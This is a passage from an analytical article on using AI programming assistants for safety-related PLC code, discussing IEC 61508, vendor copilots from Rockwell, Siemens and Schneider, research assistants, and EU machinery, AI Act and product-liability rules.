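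The word "design" in clause 12.3 causes a related difficulty. Marszal says the committee kept it vague on purpose because its members disagreed. Some want a design document that people review and approve, while others accept a mental construct that gets the engineer from the requirements to the code. A mental design is tolerable when the person who has it also draws the rungs and can explain them to an assessor. When a model draws the rungs, there may be nobody who has the design in mind and can explain them. An engineer who uses generated code therefore needs a written design more than one who programs by hand, even if the requirements in the standard are the same for both.

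Clause 12.3 also requires the design to be traceable to the safety requirements and to allow a functional safety assessment. Marszal treats that assessment as an audit in which the assessor spot-checks whether the team did the work as planned. Suppose one of a plant's 40 safety functions has a faulty program, and the assessor picks 8 functions at random to examine closely. The assessor has a 20% chance of picking the faulty one, and might still overlook the fault. An assessor's acceptance therefore can't replace the team's own checks of every generated program.

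Some of Marszal's practical advice applies well to code written by language models. A program may call the same voting routine for three pressure transmitters and then for three temperature transmitters, and old pressure values must not affect the second vote. The manufacturer's ready-made voting block already prevents this. A model that writes its own voting routine has to solve the problem again, so engineers have good reason to forbid models from writing one.

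Marszal also recommends keeping any non-safety logic in a safety PLC on separate, clearly named pages, so that editing it doesn't accidentally break a safety function. Names alone are weak protection when an agent does the editing, so the programming software should block the agent from changing the safety pages.

### The PLC makers' own assistants

Rockwell Automation has built such a refusal into *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, which can write ladder diagrams and Structured Text for ordinary programs. According to its help text, it "can explain, but cannot modify, safety-related PLC code and device configuration". Including device configuration is sensible, because a wrong range setting on an input card can keep the feed valve open just as a wrong rung can.

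A wrong explanation can also do harm. Suppose an engineer asks the copilot about the faulty draft, in which the reset line comes after the trip line, and gets the answer that high pressure always overrides the button. The code is unchanged, but the engineer may now stop looking for the fault. IEC 61508 associates this kind of error with a T2 tool. Rockwell warns that the copilot may display inaccurate information and advises users to verify its answers against the online help, but to check an answer about a particular rung, the engineer has to read the rung.

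According to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio*, engineers can reduce manual coding of safety logic by using ready-made instructions for emergency stops, guard doors, light curtains and pull cords. An engineer who wants a language model's help with the remaining logic would have to get a draft from another tool and enter it by hand.

Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent works directly in TIA Portal, the company's programming software. It writes ladder diagrams and Structured Text, generates tests and fixes compile errors. The product page doesn't mention safety programs, so a buyer would need to ask Siemens whether the agent can open, write or change the safety part of a project.

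Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an independent article, reports that Siemens doesn't guarantee that the generated code is correct in syntax or meaning, and tells engineers to check it. Antomatix's earlier article, *Siemens engineering Copilot*, relays similar advice from the manual for the agent's predecessor, which is to check the code's syntax, semantics and safety before using it on a real machine. Automatic repairs of compile errors need particular care, because they can turn a latch that failed to compile into one that compiles but has the wrong priority.

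Schneider Electric lists "determinism over probability" among its principles and limits its copilot with validated libraries, hardware constraints and knowledge of the customer's application. It claims the copilot cuts development time by 30 to 50%. Experts review the generated logic and feed their corrections back, but the company's article doesn't mention safety programs either. Partin, a Schneider representative, told ProFood World that the user still needs an engineer who understands "the machine, the process, and the safety implications".

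According to the same ProFood World report, the model adapts within an engineer's workspace when the engineer corrects its code. This is convenient for ordinary programs but would complicate a safety project, because a tool that changes with every correction has no obvious version to qualify. A safety team would need to switch the adaptation off, or treat every draft as the output of an unknown tool and rely entirely on its own checks.

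The other makers leave the decision to the user. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* describes engineers reviewing and approving every result from the company's assistant. WAGO, another German controller maker, states in its PLC Agent manual (2026) that whoever sets up or operates an installation is responsible for its safety and must comply with the applicable laws and standards.

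A manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep an unqualified tool away from products it sells as certified, so Rockwell's exclusion doesn't prove that its model can't write safe logic. Nor is the other makers' silence permission to use their models. Rockwell's rule has the advantage that an assessor can confirm it by trying to make the copilot change a safety rung.

### An assistant that passed a safety exam

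Some developers also want models to help with the safety work around the program. *SafeFlow*, by Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues, describes two assistants from a project by the Austrian research centre Pro2Future with Siemens Austria and Graz University of Technology. One answers questions about standards such as IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, and passed an official functional safety certification exam with 70% of its answers correct. The other writes code that tests PLC programs, with 93% correctness.

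The exam result is impressive as a test of knowledge, since engineers take such exams to show their competence, but a project needs many correct answers in a row. If an engineer relied on the assistant for ten independent judgements as hard as the exam questions, all ten would be right only about 3% of the time. A human candidate who scored 70% could be just as unreliable, but would normally have some experience of real plants and could look things up or ask a colleague when unsure.

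The 93% figure applies to test code, so it doesn't show how well the assistant would write a safety program. Jelidi and colleagues also don't define "correctness". If the rate applied to individual tests, about 8 of the feed valve's 108 would be wrong. Some would fail a correct program, which an engineer would soon notice, but others would pass a faulty one, and the fault might go unnoticed until the pressure rose. An assessor would need to know how many of the wrong tests would pass a faulty program.

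The project's wider aim is to support hazard analysis, the definition of safety functions and the writing of safety documents. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS has tried something similar for a work cell that a person shares with a robot arm. Its *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* reports that, in preliminary tests, language models helped the institute identify hazards, derive safety requirements and find gaps in existing documents. The institute considers these models too unreliable to do the tasks independently, but useful under an expert's supervision. Having AI directly create control programs that meet all the safety requirements is a goal for later work.

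Both projects would have a model help write the requirements, which is riskier than having it write only the ladder diagram. A missed hazard gets no safety function, so later tests of the code cannot reveal the omission.

### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers products such as presses, robots and packaging machines. The vessel with the feed valve would fall mainly under the rules for pressure equipment, so a press with a light curtain is a better example here.

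The regulation has special rules for some machine learning. According to TÜV Austria's slides, the final text dropped an article from the 2022 version that referred to the AI Act. It kept the term "self-evolving behaviour" in Annex I, Part A, in connection with safety components. Manufacturers of products listed in Part A must involve an independent conformity assessment body.

Suppose a language model writes the ladder diagram that stops a press when a hand breaks the light curtain. The diagram has no self-evolving behaviour, because it doesn't learn or change once it is in the controller, so using a model to write it doesn't put the press in this category. A camera system that learned to recognise hands and kept learning in the factory would clearly belong in it. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its training ended before delivery.

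The manufacturer has the same duties whether a programmer or a model wrote the code. It must assess the risks, design a control system that doesn't lead to hazardous situations, and prepare technical documentation. A national authority can request the source code or programming logic of the safety-related software if it needs this to check conformity. The regulation also requires a record of the versions of safety software loaded after the machine goes on the market.

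The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also regulates what is in the product. Under its product rules, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by listed EU laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date when the duties for these systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, so a manufacturer of an AI safety component has to check which date is in force.

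For generated code, the definition of an AI system matters more than the date. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The ladder diagram for the press does not infer, because it applies the same fixed conditions in every scan.

A recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Someone could argue that this exclusion doesn't cover rungs written by a model. The argument seems weak, since the recital gives the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI, and the finished diagram cannot infer. It is weaker still if an engineer reviews and adopts every rung.

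The programming assistant is an AI system, but it stays in the engineering office and isn't a component of the press. An AI agent that decided at run time whether the press should stop would be performing a safety function, and both laws could apply to it in full. CISA and its partners also advise against using AI this way.

### Who is responsible if generated code fails

Under both laws, the press's program is conventional software, so the usual parties remain responsible for it. The manufacturer declares that the machine meets the Machinery Regulation and can't pass that duty to a language model or its supplier. The employer must provide and maintain safe equipment. In a process plant, the operating company is responsible for the plant's safety, even if it hired an integrator to write the shutdown program.

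A factory can also become a manufacturer in law without meaning to. Suppose its engineers ask an assistant to change the press's safety program in a way the original manufacturer didn't plan. If the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require significant new protective measures, it counts as a substantial modification under the regulation, and the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties for what it changed. An assistant may make such a change in only a few minutes, so the factory needs a rule about who may request one.

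The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A machine builder could therefore be liable if a press fails to stop and injures someone, even if its engineers had carefully reviewed the code the language model wrote. In slides from 2023, TÜV Austria still expected a separate directive on liability for AI, but the Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

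An injured worker could also claim against the assistant's supplier, a less obvious target, by arguing that the assistant was itself a defective product. The worker would have to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even though the supplier had warned that engineers must check the code. The machine builder's claim against the supplier would depend largely on their contract, and makers such as WAGO write their documents accordingly. A disclaimer between two companies doesn't remove the injured person's rights under the directive.

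Records matter in court as well as in the safety assessment. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but that is difficult without the drafts, reviews and test results it should have kept.
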